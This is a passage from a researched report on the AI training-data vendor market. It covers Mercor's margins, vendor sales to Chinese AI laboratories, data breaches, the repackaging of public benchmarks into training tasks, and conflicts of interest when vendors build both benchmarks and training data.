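Mercor's gross margin across its whole business is much lower. The Information reported that it was about 27 per cent in 2025 and 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

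Repeated sales can explain the gap. If a dataset costs $70 to make and every buyer pays $100, the margin is 30 per cent after one sale, 65 per cent after two, 83 per cent after four and 90 per cent after seven. micro1's figure would then match a dataset with four to seven buyers. But micro1 could reach the same margin with fewer buyers if it made the data more cheaply, and Inc. Russia reports that the company now generates some products, such as video descriptions, automatically. Accounting could also explain the margin, since later sales would show almost no costs if micro1 counted all of the experts' pay against the original order.

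Mercor forecasts that its gross margin will rise to 46 per cent in 2027 and 56 per cent in 2030, as it grows and its mix of business changes. If custom work earns 30 per cent and finished datasets earn 85 per cent, finished datasets would have to make up about 29 per cent of sales for the average to reach 46 per cent. The forecast may reflect other changes, since Mercor also expects to sell more evaluation and training services to ordinary companies. A vendor that pays two-thirds of its revenue to experts still has a strong reason to resell whatever its contracts allow.

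### Sales to Chinese laboratories

Resale to China has attracted the most attention. Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. According to Roko's Basilisk, an AI newsletter, Forbes got this figure from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Those executives know their own budgets but can only estimate what the other laboratories spend, and the entrepreneurs work in the market they were describing.

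EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) says that the half-billion figure includes data-labelling services in general and that Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments. ChinaTalk, which also uses the figure, says only that "a chunk" of the data comes as RL environments.

Figures for two of the vendors allow a rough check on the total. Chinese customers brought in about 2 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forbes's figures in Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026). Mercor's revenue for the half-year was $614 million, and sales were rising, so the quarter's revenue was probably between $310 million and $400 million. Two per cent of that would be $6 million to $8 million, or about $25 million to $32 million a year. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, earns at least $50 million a year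 from Chinese customers, half of its $100 million in annual recurring revenue, according to ChinaTalk.

Mercor and AfterQuery therefore account for about $80 million between them, or a sixth of the $500 million. The other $420 million would have to come from Surge, Turing and smaller companies. Estimates of Surge's revenue in recent years are mostly around $1 billion, so unless the others sell far more in China than anyone has reported, Surge would have to earn a large part of its revenue there. The $500 million total may be too high, and even if it is right, it is less than a tenth of the latest combined gross run rate of Mercor, Handshake, Surge and micro1.

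Forbes, citing documents it had obtained, named Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the buyers and Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as the American sellers, according to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. Some of the sellers' contracts were for off-the-shelf datasets.

ChinaTalk's investigation in November 2026 raised the number of vendors to nine, adding Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. EconoTimes points out that the strength of the evidence varies, and the companies listed did not necessarily sell environments. The best-documented case is still Mercor's sale of software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier seen messages suggesting that an Alibaba employee bought from Mercor, but they didn't show what was for sale. Mercor has also published a guide describing how it used 1,928 expert tasks to train one of Alibaba's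 Qwen models, but that was Mercor's own demonstration and doesn't show that Alibaba bought the tasks.

Tencent also prepared a request for training data beyond office work, covering finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems, according to Roko's Basilisk. The request doesn't show what Tencent bought. ChinaTalk warns that environments for cybersecurity or biology could help a model do dangerous things, but its investigation did not establish that the reported sales covered either field.

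Chinese laboratories also differ in how much they buy. A vendor told 虎嗅网 that DeepSeek had created a data-purchasing job, MiniMax had only recently begun to set up a purchasing process, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had increased their outside purchases in 2026. Some of those purchases presumably go to Chinese vendors. Lambert's observations in the bayesiansapien digest suggest that Chinese laboratories often thought the data on sale was poor and preferred to build environments themselves, with researchers spending a good deal of their own time on the work.

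Sources disagree about how much Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, buys from outside vendors. The vendor who spoke to 虎嗅网 said that Kimi rarely buys outside data, but Kourabi and Patel believed in January 2026 that Surge was selling environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played "a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot made a few important purchases. Kourabi and Patel base their argument on the models' better slides and spreadsheets, which they attribute to RL training on such work, but environments the laboratories built themselves could have had the same effect.

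### What a second buyer gains

A Chinese laboratory that buys a dataset after an American one has used it gets some assurance that the tasks work. ChinaTalk cites reports that Chinese laboratories ask for exactly the products that OpenAI and Anthropic bought, to avoid wasting money on the many bad ones. Sean Cai, an AI data consultant, told Forbes that much of the data behind the progress of American models also ends up in Chinese laboratories.

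ChinaTalk argues that this saves scarce computing power, and cites a study which found that rollouts take more than 70 per cent of the time in RL training. Rollouts also need a lot of fast memory, which Chinese chips lack. However, the 70 per cent figure doesn't measure the saving, because a laboratory still has to do rollouts when it trains on a good environment. It avoids only the trial runs on environments that turn out to be useless, and nobody has published figures for how many of those a typical laboratory does.

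An exclusive contract stops a vendor from selling the same dataset again, but the vendor keeps what it learned while making it. A vendor that has built a copy of PowerPoint for an American laboratory knows which parts of the software caused bugs and which lines of the rubric rewarded bad slides. It can avoid those mistakes when it builds a different copy for a Chinese customer. ChinaTalk sees a sign of this in Surge's catalogue, which advertises environments "built by the same experts behind our frontier-lab work".

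A laboratory can write a contract that forbids a vendor from reselling its tasks, and can check for copies if it ever sees a rival's dataset. The vendor's experience is much harder to restrict, because the vendor needs it to do good work for any client, including the laboratory that paid for it. Many experts also work on projects for several vendors over time. A laboratory that wants to keep this experience to itself may have to hire the people who have it.

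Both kinds of reuse differ from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. A Chinese laboratory can do that without a data vendor, by asking an American model for thousands of slide decks. Critics of the vendors sometimes confuse these practices. An American laboratory could address resale in its contracts with vendors, but it has to address distillation by limiting how people use its model.

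### The vendors' replies and the political dispute

The vendors have said little publicly about their Chinese customers. According to Forbes BiH, some declined to comment and others said they don't disclose their clients. None of the four vendors replied to the New York Post when it covered the story at the end of August (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*).

Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told the Post that these companies should not get American government contracts while also helping "a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company". Tencent, which is on the Pentagon's list of such companies, disputes the designation. *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), an account of the Post's article by the Chinese outlet 观察者网, adds that Surge has had small contracts with the US Army and Air Force and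 that Mercor reportedly won a government contract in July 2026. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, replied to McCaul and the Post that the trade was ordinary commerce in which both countries had strengths, and that political pressure would damage the reputation of American companies.

In October, Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, an American free-market advocacy group, called for targeted restrictions on sales of training data to China and closer scrutiny of government contractors that make such sales. The group's report relied on Forbes's estimate that the trade is worth $500 million, so it isn't independent evidence of the trade's size.

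Meeting McCaul's demand would cost Mercor little at present, because it earns little in China, but would be ruinous for a company like AfterQuery if half of its revenue is really at stake. Mercor seems to expect more business from Asia, however. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people who say the company plans to open an office there in 2027 and find more customers in the region, including Chinese AI developers.

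American vendors selling to Chinese laboratories will face local competition. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that Chinese venture firms were trying to build data companies to undercut American prices. By September UniPat, a Chinese vendor less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating an investment of about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. 虎嗅网 names Alibaba as the rumoured lead investor and Tencent as a participant. If that is right, two of the American vendors' reported customers would be funding an alternative. An American ban on sales would then have less effect on Chinese laboratories, although they would still lose access to products that American laboratories had already tried.

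Some of the sharpest criticism of Mercor comes from people who built competing companies. Ali Ansari, micro1's chief executive, wrote on X in July 2026 that his company, unlike some rivals, doesn't sell to Chinese model developers. He said the results of such sales were already visible in Moonshot's Kimi K3. Ansari offered no comparison showing which of the model's abilities came from purchased data, and micro1 would benefit if American laboratories moved their orders away from vendors with Chinese customers.

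The argument became public in early December. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, relays a Forbes report that Ansari and a founder of Scale AI had attacked Mercor over its sales to China. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that the company has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1 per cent of its revenue. He denied that Mercor was helping those customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

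China accounted for about 2 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter, or $6 million to $8 million. Mercor's sales have since grown so fast that the same amount would now be about 1 per cent of a quarter's revenue, at the $250 million a month that Foody claimed in November. Foody's figure for China therefore doesn't mean that Mercor has cut back there.

According to the article's headline, Mercor sold "OpenAI's and Anthropic's data" to China. This could mean that Mercor broke an exclusive contract, resold datasets that its contracts allowed it to resell, or used its experience with American laboratories to make new ones. ChinaTalk's evidence of the sale to Alibaba doesn't establish which of these happened, because it doesn't show whether an American laboratory had bought the same environments or on what terms.

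### Breaches of confidentiality

Laboratories also have to trust vendors to protect the data they hold. On 30 March 2026 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor. The group said the data included profiles of job candidates, personal information, video interviews with experts and source code, according to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. Outsiders don't know how much of it was training data or revealed how the laboratories develop their models.

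The asking price for the stolen data was reportedly $1 million, on non-exclusive terms. Kannegieter compares this with the more than $1.5 million a day that Mercor was paying its contractors, and argues that the data could have cost many times the asking price to produce. That depends on how much of the stolen material came from finished projects. The low price is a poor guide to what the data is worth to a laboratory, because a buyer of stolen files can't inspect them properly or use them openly.

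Meta paused its work with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared the breach had exposed secrets about its product development. The work had not resumed by July, according to 茄子. Meta could leave more easily than most customers because it owns almost half of Scale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still among Mercor's top customers that summer, and Mercor's run rate had doubled since early in the year. Most of Mercor's large customers evidently cared more about the supply of experts than about the breach.

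Mercor faced at least seven class actions within two weeks in April, according to Коммерсантъ's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The suits mainly concern the personal data of contractors and applicants, but they also allege that Mercor trained customers' models on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor called the allegations speculative and promised to refute them in court. If the allegation about training material were true, laboratories would have to worry about where a vendor's data came from as well as who receives it next.

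Information can leak through contractors as well as through break-ins. Former Mercor employees told Forbes that North Korean operatives had used stolen identities to get work as contractors, according to CzechCrunch's *Pád nejmladších self-made miliardářů světa*. Some of them reportedly worked on projects for Anthropic and other American laboratories, where they could see what training data those laboratories were collecting. An exclusive contract does not prevent this, because the vendor has to show the tasks to the people who write them. More than 30,000 contractors are active at Mercor each week, so the company has many people to check.

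Vendors also guard customer information from one another. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale employee, accusing them of misappropriating trade secrets. Scale alleged that the employee took confidential documents about its customer strategies and tried to win one of its largest customers for Mercor. These are a competitor's unproven allegations. The information at issue concerns what a particular laboratory wants and how to sell to it, and a rival vendor could use it to compete for the next contract without copying any tasks.

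## How public benchmarks enter the products vendors sell

Laboratories want better scores on well-known benchmarks, and vendors can know this without seeing confidential documents. This has led to a claim that vendors mostly repackage public benchmarks.

The claim could mean that a vendor resells tasks that anyone can download, makes new tasks from the same public code, or writes new tasks in a benchmark's format. It could also mean that a vendor uses benchmark scores to sell its data or publishes its own benchmarks. A laboratory wastes money if it pays for a file it could have downloaded, but if it buys 1,500 new tasks in a familiar format, it may have received what it ordered.

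### Re-hosting public tasks

The clearest example of re-hosting comes from Prime Intellect, which provides computing and software for training models. Its *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026, describes how the company brought 23 public task sets into one system. The sets contain about 365,000 tasks, of which 198,000 involve software engineering, 28,600 require typing commands in a terminal, and 137,600 require searching for information. About 11,000 of the tasks, or 3 per cent, come from benchmarks and other published test questions.

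Each set originally had its own way of starting the software and scoring an attempt. Prime Intellect kept the scoring and put a common interface around it, so a laboratory can switch between sets without rewriting its training code. Prime Intellect also hides the grading material until an attempt is over. The original containers for R2E-Gym, one of the sets, left the tests where a model could read them.

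The company then put several of the coding sets through the same kind of before-and-after check that SWE-rebench's makers used.

| Task set | Tasks before checking | Tasks kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 15% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 53% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80% |

The SWE-rebench figure includes whole programming languages that Prime Intellect dropped because their containers were broken. Even so, the table shows that free tasks can need a lot of repair, which a laboratory might reasonably pay for.

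Prime Intellect does all this openly. It credits the researchers who made each set, keeps their licences and publishes a list of the tasks it removed. Anyone can install the software, and the company presumably earns money when customers run the tasks on its machines. It has also offered bounties for building environments. Barber and Denain report that some bounties are for environments based on prominent benchmarks, while others cover textbook questions or AI research tasks. Some people are therefore paid to convert public benchmarks, but nobody presents the results as private.

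Selling public tasks as private ones would be more serious, and Prime Intellect's collection is not evidence of it. To prove it, an outsider would have to compare a vendor's deliveries with the public sets, which vendors make difficult. According to Turing's *Delivering 12,000+ SWE-Bench-Style Tasks With Execution-Grounded Validation*, for example, a prospective buyer has to sign a non-disclosure agreement before receiving a sample. The buyer can then search the public sets for the same repository and the same fix, which would easily catch a straight copy. A vendor caught this way could lose a customer worth millions of dollars a year, which is a good reason not to try it, but that risk does little to protect a laboratory that never checks.

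### New tasks from the same public code

Turing supplied its 12,000 tasks to an unnamed client. The client wanted tasks like those in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from public code, but SWE-bench covers only Python. Turing collected tasks in more than ten programming languages from the code-sharing site GitHub.

Much of the work went into checking the tasks. Software first rated each task on how clearly the issue report described the problem and how fairly the tests judged a solution. An engineer with at least five years' experience reviewed the ratings, and a second with at least eight years' experience reviewed the result. If a test relied on a function that the report didn't mention, the reviewers added a hint giving its name and location.

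Before delivery, Turing confirmed that each repository was still public and that the project still accepted the fix. The answers are therefore public, and the client paid for selection, working containers and review rather than for secret answers. A model that saw a fix in pre-training may repeat it from memory, which makes the task look easier than it is and less useful for RL.

*SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process at Turing. Turing started with 137,048 pull requests, got 28,513 of them running with readable test results, and kept 11,133 tasks after quality checks. The tasks came from 3,971 repositories, compared with 12 for the original SWE-bench. Even if Turing's set included all 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, almost four-fifths of it would be new.

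The set also includes many feature requests, which SWE-bench mostly leaves out. When a pull request adds a feature, its tests often call code that doesn't exist yet, so the old version of the program may not start. Most automated methods discard such tasks as broken. Wang and colleagues take the failure as a sign that the feature was missing, and keep the task if the new tests pass once the programmer's code is in place. In a sample of 488 of their tasks, 38.5 per cent of the linked issues were feature requests, compared with about 9 per cent in SWE-bench.

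Turing has also used the same source on a smaller scale. Its *Benchmarking Model Fidelity with 500 Expert-Verified Software Engineering Tasks* describes 500 tasks that experts chose from more than 2,000 resolved issues. SWE-bench Verified also has 500 tasks.

The problems and solutions were already public, so to that extent it is fair to call this repackaging. But most of them were not in the benchmark, and Prime Intellect's checks show that turning public code into reliable tasks takes work. Researchers give away task sets made the same way, so a vendor like Turing has to offer better checking or wider coverage to justify its price.

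### Private tasks in a public format

A benchmark's format covers the files in each task and how software runs and grades the task. Each task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, has its own environment, a human-written solution, and tests. If a vendor writes new tasks in the same format, a laboratory that already runs Terminal-Bench can use them almost immediately.

Toloka employs a network of experts and sells finished datasets for training and testing. Its *Data your model hasn't seen and can't game* presents a catalogue with nine products for text and software work, each with a list of "related benchmarks".

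| Toloka product | Tasks | Link to public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 1,500 | "Terminal-Bench 4.0 compliant" |
| Agentic Coding | 1,300 | Delivered in Terminal-Bench 4 format |
| SciCode | 2,000 | Runs in the software for SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 200 | Follows the benchmark's format and subject categories |
| Enterprise Tool Use | Over 2,500 | Related to τ², MCP-Atlas and BFCL |
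| Frontier STEM | 2,000 | Related to Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA, AIME and AMO-Bench |
| Enterprise Workflows | 500 | Related to τ³, AutomationBench and Toolathlon |
| Real Office Knowledge Work | Over 200 | Related to GDPval and APEX-Agents |
| Screen-Use | 650 on mobile apps | Related to WebArena |

Toloka makes the first four products in the format of a specific benchmark. They contain 5,000 tasks, a little under half of the total.

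The Terminal-Bench-Science product resembles its benchmark most closely, because it follows the benchmark's subject categories as well as its format. A model trained on these 200 tasks practises the kinds of work the benchmark measures. The link is much looser for Frontier STEM. Toloka says people with doctorates wrote those problems, yet one of the related benchmarks is AIME, a competition for American secondary-school students. Here "related" mainly means that the data might help to improve a model's score on the benchmark.

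Unlike the tasks in a copied benchmark, many of Toloka's are adjusted for training. A strong model passes each task in the Terminal-Bench 4 product between one and five times in eight attempts. For Frontier STEM, the pass rate ranges from 10 to 75 per cent over eight runs. The Terminal-Bench-Science tasks are harder, and the model Toloka used to set their difficulty solved each one at most once in four attempts.

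Toloka says on its own page that it keeps the data uncontaminated because the data "has never been published". If that is true, Toloka is not reselling public tasks. But Toloka doesn't say there how closely the tasks imitate a benchmark, and unpublished data can still end up in a model's training. Toloka licenses these datasets for both training and testing, and any number of laboratories can buy them, so a laboratory that buys one as a private test can't be sure that a competing model hasn't already been trained on it.

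Other vendors sell data in the same formats. Turing's *Coding datasets for post-training evaluation and agent reasoning* advertises "benchmark-aligned datasets" and more than 900 coding tasks compatible with Aider, an open-source coding assistant with its own benchmark. Turing's *Expert Coding Data Built for Frontier Standards* offers SWE-bench++ as an expanded set of tasks in the SWE-bench format.

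Two Surge AI products are harder to classify because they share names with public benchmarks. "Toolathlon" covers long tasks with office documents, company systems and live online services. "GDPval-Verified" takes its name from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Surge describes it as tasks modelled on real work in 30 domains, each with an expert's answer. In SWE-bench Verified, "Verified" means that people checked tasks from an existing benchmark. Surge may likewise have corrected GDPval's public tasks, but its description fits new tasks equally well, and Surge doesn't say which it used. Of the products in these two catalogues, this pair is the most likely to contain public tasks, but the only evidence is their names.

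It is similarly unclear where Revelo, a smaller vendor, got the 20 coding tasks in its *SWE-Bench-Pro Hard*. The name refers to a benchmark made by Scale AI, which could mean that Revelo selected the tasks from Scale's public ones or wrote them in the same style. Despite the word "Hard", Revelo's own ratings put four of the 20 in its "easy" or "trivial" groups.

### Benchmark scores as a sales argument

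A benchmark can also affect what a vendor charges. Someone at the Sequoia Capital event asked Brendan Foody how Mercor prices its data. He replied that customers "want to be at the frontier on a given leaderboard", and that Mercor works backwards from what that is worth to them.

Suppose a laboratory would pay $10 million to lead a ranking of legal work, and Mercor thinks this would take 5,000 tasks. Mercor could then charge up to $2,000 a task. Foody said the company also considers its costs. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs $1,500 to make, so a price of $2,000 would leave a margin of $500. If leading the ranking were worth only $5 million to the laboratory, Mercor could charge at most $1,000 and would lose money on the task. A benchmark's popularity can therefore affect which tasks are worth making.

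Foody didn't say that the leaderboard has to be public, and laboratories also have internal tests. Surge offers to charge only when its data improves "the metrics that matter", but it doesn't say whether those metrics are public either. It advertises "published gains on public benchmarks" on the same page, so it evidently expects public scores to persuade buyers.

According to a 2025 press report, contractors were working to raise xAI's rank on a public coding leaderboard. This would be a more direct example, but it is unconfirmed, so the vendors' own statements are better evidence that public rankings drive some purchases.

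Toloka supports its sales pitch with an experiment. It trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, on 1,540 of its simulated business tasks in one pass of 72 steps. It then compared the trained model with the original on three benchmarks not used in the training.

| Benchmark | Gain in percentage points | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| τ³ Retail | 8.9 | Tasks solved on the first attempt |
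| Toolathlon | 4.3 | Tasks solved on the first attempt |
| AutomationBench | 3.4 | Partial credit |

Toloka says the 95 per cent confidence intervals for these gains do not fall below zero, so luck in the choice of test questions is an unlikely explanation. It also found that after training, the model consulted the company's knowledge base before changing any records in 81.5 per cent of test tasks, up from 49.6 per cent before training. This habit should be useful outside a benchmark as well, because an employee who looks up the refund policy before issuing a refund will make fewer mistakes.

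The gains were larger where the test resembled the training data. Most of the training tasks involved business operations and customer support, and the model gained 9.6 and 7.6 points on those parts of AutomationBench. Its overall gain was 3.4 points, so its average gain on the other parts must have been below 3.4, and its scores on some may have fallen.

The three benchmarks are the ones Toloka lists as related to its Enterprise Workflows product. They are external in that Toloka didn't train on their questions, but it chose them because they measure the kind of work it sells. It published no results for the benchmarks related to its other business product, Enterprise Tool Use. At least 1,040 of the 1,540 training tasks probably came from that product, because Enterprise Workflows has only 500 tasks.

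A laboratory deciding whether to buy would also want to know how much the model would have gained from free public tasks or another vendor's data, but Toloka offers no such comparison. It also doesn't report a second training run, which would show how much the gains vary by chance. A result on a 27-billion-parameter model may not carry over to the much larger models that leading laboratories train. The experiment is decent evidence that the data can improve some benchmark scores, but it doesn't establish that the data is worth its price, which Toloka doesn't publish.

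### Benchmarks made by vendors

Some vendors make the benchmarks themselves. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, created Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions. Scale's staff also made SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides its 1,865 tasks into three parts. The researchers published 731, kept 858 similar ones private, and made 276 from 18 private repositories of startup code. Scale bought this code from the startups and keeps it private. For the public part, the researchers chose repositories whose licences require anyone who distributes software based on the code to share that software on the same terms. They hoped this would discourage laboratories from training on the code.

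GPT-5 solved 41.8 per cent of the public tasks but only 15.7 per cent of the startup tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute this kind of gap to the difficulty of business code. GPT-5 may also have done better on the public tasks because it had seen some of the public code in pre-training, despite the licences. The 858 private tasks are a better comparison because they resemble the public ones. If a new model does much better on the published tasks than on the private ones, it has probably trained on the published tasks. Prime Intellect has since added the 731 published tasks to its collection, where a laboratory can use them for training with a single command.

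APEX-Agents, one of Mercor's APEX benchmarks, tests models in simulated workplaces of the kind Mercor sells to laboratories. Foody used the benchmark's legal environment to explain the product at the Sequoia Capital event. Turing advertises SWE-bench++ on the same page as its training data and invites developers to request an evaluation of their model. Other data companies have published smaller tests. Snorkel AI released Senior SWE-Bench, which has 50 tasks, and worked with Bespoke Labs and researchers on a set of 100 terminal tasks.

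These benchmarks influence what other vendors sell. Toloka lists Mercor's APEX-Agents as related to its own office-work product, and Humanity's Last Exam as related to its science problems. A vendor with a popular benchmark can therefore shape demand for a category of data, including data its competitors make.

OpenAI went further and commissioned its own benchmark. In November 2024, Epoch AI, which later published Barber and Denain's study, announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had worked on. OpenAI's part in funding it became public only the following month, when the company announced a record score for its o3 model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

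According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch can test any company's model on the problems, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. Many of the mathematicians did not know who was paying, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, brought this complaint to wider attention. Epoch acknowledged that its contract would have let it tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

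OpenAI received the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still completing when it published the terms. For that set, OpenAI was to receive only the problems. OpenAI had reportedly promised, but only verbally, not to train on any of the material.

The 50 withheld solutions provide some protection, but 50 problems are too few to detect anything but a large effect. If a model's true success rate on such problems is 25 per cent, chance alone could move its score on 50 of them by about 12 points in either direction. OpenAI also has the questions, so it could hire mathematicians to solve them. When o3 set its record, outsiders therefore had to trust OpenAI, which owned the test, though none of this shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath.

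### When the same company sells training data and benchmarks

Toloka has a conflict of interest in its Agentic Coding product because it sells the tasks for training and also uses them in Toloka Arena, its comparison of AI models. Toloka says that Arena has no public test questions, which stops most laboratories from training on the test. But a laboratory that licenses Agentic Coding receives the tasks and could train on them before Toloka tests its model. Toloka may hold some tasks back to prevent this, but it mentions no such safeguard in its catalogue.

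Turing could have the same problem with SWE-bench++, because an unnamed client may have bought some of the benchmark's tasks. The benchmark contains 11,133 tasks in 11 languages, and the client received more than 12,000 tasks in over ten languages. Turing doesn't say whether the two sets overlap.

A benchmark can also favour its maker even if it shares no tasks with the products the maker sells. Suppose a vendor publishes a legal test on which every model does badly. Each laboratory learns that its model is weak at legal work, and the vendor already employs lawyers who could help fix that. The test may be sound, but the vendor still has a reason to choose fields where it has experts and to set tasks that current models fail.

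Scale has an additional conflict of interest because it also ranks models. In September 2025 it launched SEAL Showdown, a public ranking based on votes from people in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Meta had bought 49 per cent of Scale three months earlier, so Scale was now ranking models that compete with those of its part-owner. The voters were unpaid volunteers, which makes it harder for Scale to influence the result directly, but Scale chose the voting system and how to count the votes.

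Vendors justify making both tests and training tasks by arguing that both need a realistic problem and a reliable grader. Foody said that the graders Mercor builds work for either purpose, and Toloka lets customers make its graders more lenient for training and stricter for testing. Some buyers agree. A researcher at a smaller laboratory told Barber and Denain that the best people to make environments are probably those "who create benchmarks that actually get used". If vendors stopped publishing benchmarks, the public would lose tests made by some of the people most qualified to write them.

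Vendors can also argue that practice on benchmark-like tasks teaches skills useful elsewhere. At the Sequoia Capital event, Foody said Mercor had trained GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, on 1,800 tasks from APEX-Agents. The computing cost about $500,000. The model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7 to 26.6 per cent, and Foody said it also improved on GDPval, a benchmark Mercor did not make. But he gave no figures for GDPval and described the gains on some other benchmarks as "nominal". He also didn't explain how Mercor separated the training tasks from those it used to measure the improvement.

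Wang and colleagues report a smaller effect in more detail. They trained a small model on about 5,000 attempts at SWE-smith's planted bugs, after which it solved 5 of the 300 tasks in a public benchmark that contains no Python. When they added 800 attempts at Turing's own tasks, it solved 20, which is still under 7 per cent. The benchmark and Turing's training tasks had no repositories in common, so the model had not just memorised the projects. But the gain came from training on real bugs in several languages, which is close to what the benchmark tests.

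These experiments support a modest version of the vendors' argument. Training on benchmark-like tasks improves results on new tasks of a similar kind, but vendors have published much less evidence of improvement on different kinds of work. That may be enough for a laboratory that wants a better coding agent. Someone using a leaderboard to find the best model for law in general has more reason to worry, because the leading model may belong to the laboratory that bought the tasks most like the benchmark's.

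Shared skills explain why one company makes both products, but they don't make its benchmark independent. To make it independent, the vendor would have to keep its test tasks out of everything it sells and ideally let someone else run the test. It could also disclose which ranked laboratories are its customers. Scale's private tasks are useful because they can show whether a laboratory has trained on the published ones, though not whether Scale has sold similar tasks to only some laboratories.

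### How much of the trade is repackaging

Vendors openly take material from the code that benchmarks are built from, write tasks in benchmark formats, advertise benchmark gains and publish their own benchmarks. Prime Intellect openly re-hosts public tasks. The catalogues and case studies do not show that any vendor passes off public tasks as private, and Surge's two borrowed names are too little evidence for that accusation.

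It is harder to say whether vendors "mostly" do any of this. Four of Toloka's nine text and software products follow the format of a named benchmark. Three of the eight datasets Surge AI offers share a benchmark's name or advertise compatibility with one. Surge doesn't mention a particular benchmark for the other five, which include company documents, professional charts and complex instructions.

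Both catalogues cover only finished datasets. Foody told the Sequoia Capital audience that custom work makes up "a giant portion" of Mercor's business, and that separate teams do it for individual customers. Outsiders can't see those tasks. Some may target a leaderboard, while others may teach a model to use software that no public benchmark covers. Foody also said that the newer, smaller laboratories tend to buy finished datasets because it makes little sense for ten of them to build the same thing. Benchmark-format data therefore probably makes up a larger share of their purchases than of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

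## Whether public task sets still matter for training

Laboratories' spending on private tasks has led some people to claim that public task sets, which anyone can download, are now peripheral to training. The claim can mean that public tasks are only a small share of what models train on, that public sets no longer influence which tasks people build, or that a public set would be useless even in a field where no vendor sells anything.

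These questions can have different answers. If a laboratory trained only on private tasks that its vendors had written in the format of Terminal-Bench, public tasks would still influence most of its training despite making up none of it. Someone deciding whether to spend a year writing a public task set should care most about the neglected fields, because a set there can be worth making even if it adds very little to the total.

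### What the high price of private tasks shows

The argument that public tasks make up a small share of training is based on how laboratories buy. They pay four to five times the ordinary price for exclusivity, need tasks that challenge their newest model, and buy private code and company records even though public code is free. There is good evidence for all of this, but it supports the argument less than it seems to.

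A laboratory has reason to pay for exclusive tasks, which give it something its rivals lack, but also to use free public ones, which can still improve its model. It can also download and use a public set without telling anyone, whereas a vendor learns what the laboratory is working on when it orders tasks.

Spending is a poor guide to the share of training tasks that are public, because free tasks don't appear in it. Suppose a laboratory trains on 90,000 public tasks and another 10,000 that it buys for $1,000 each. Public tasks make up 90 per cent of the total, but an outsider who looked only at the accounts would see $10 million paid to vendors and conclude that all the tasks were private.

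A fixed public set gets easier with each new model, which is a better argument against using one, but a laboratory doesn't have to use the whole set. It can run its model on every task a few times and keep the tasks that the model sometimes solves. This takes extra computing and misses some hard but useful tasks, because the model may fail them on every attempt.

Even if a laboratory could use only a small share of the public tasks, that could still be a large number compared with what vendors advertise. Prime Intellect's collection of public sets has about 365,000 tasks, while Toloka lists roughly 11,000 for text and software work and Turing's largest published delivery was a little over 12,000. If only 3 per cent of the public tasks suited a laboratory's model, the laboratory would have about as many as Toloka lists. Some of the public tasks may be duplicates, and many need repair. The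 comparison also leaves out custom work, which vendors don't publish and which may be far larger than their catalogues.

The number of tasks also doesn't determine their weight in training, because a laboratory can run eight attempts at one task and 128 at another, and an office task with hundreds of documents can use far more computing than a short search question.

The purchases of private material support the claim in some fields but not others. Almost all of Prime Intellect's 365,000 tasks involve software, terminal commands or searching for information. A laboratory that wants to train a model on contracts or company accounts will find little there and has to buy or make tasks. But public code is plentiful, and the main advantage of private code is that models are unlikely to have seen it.

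### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

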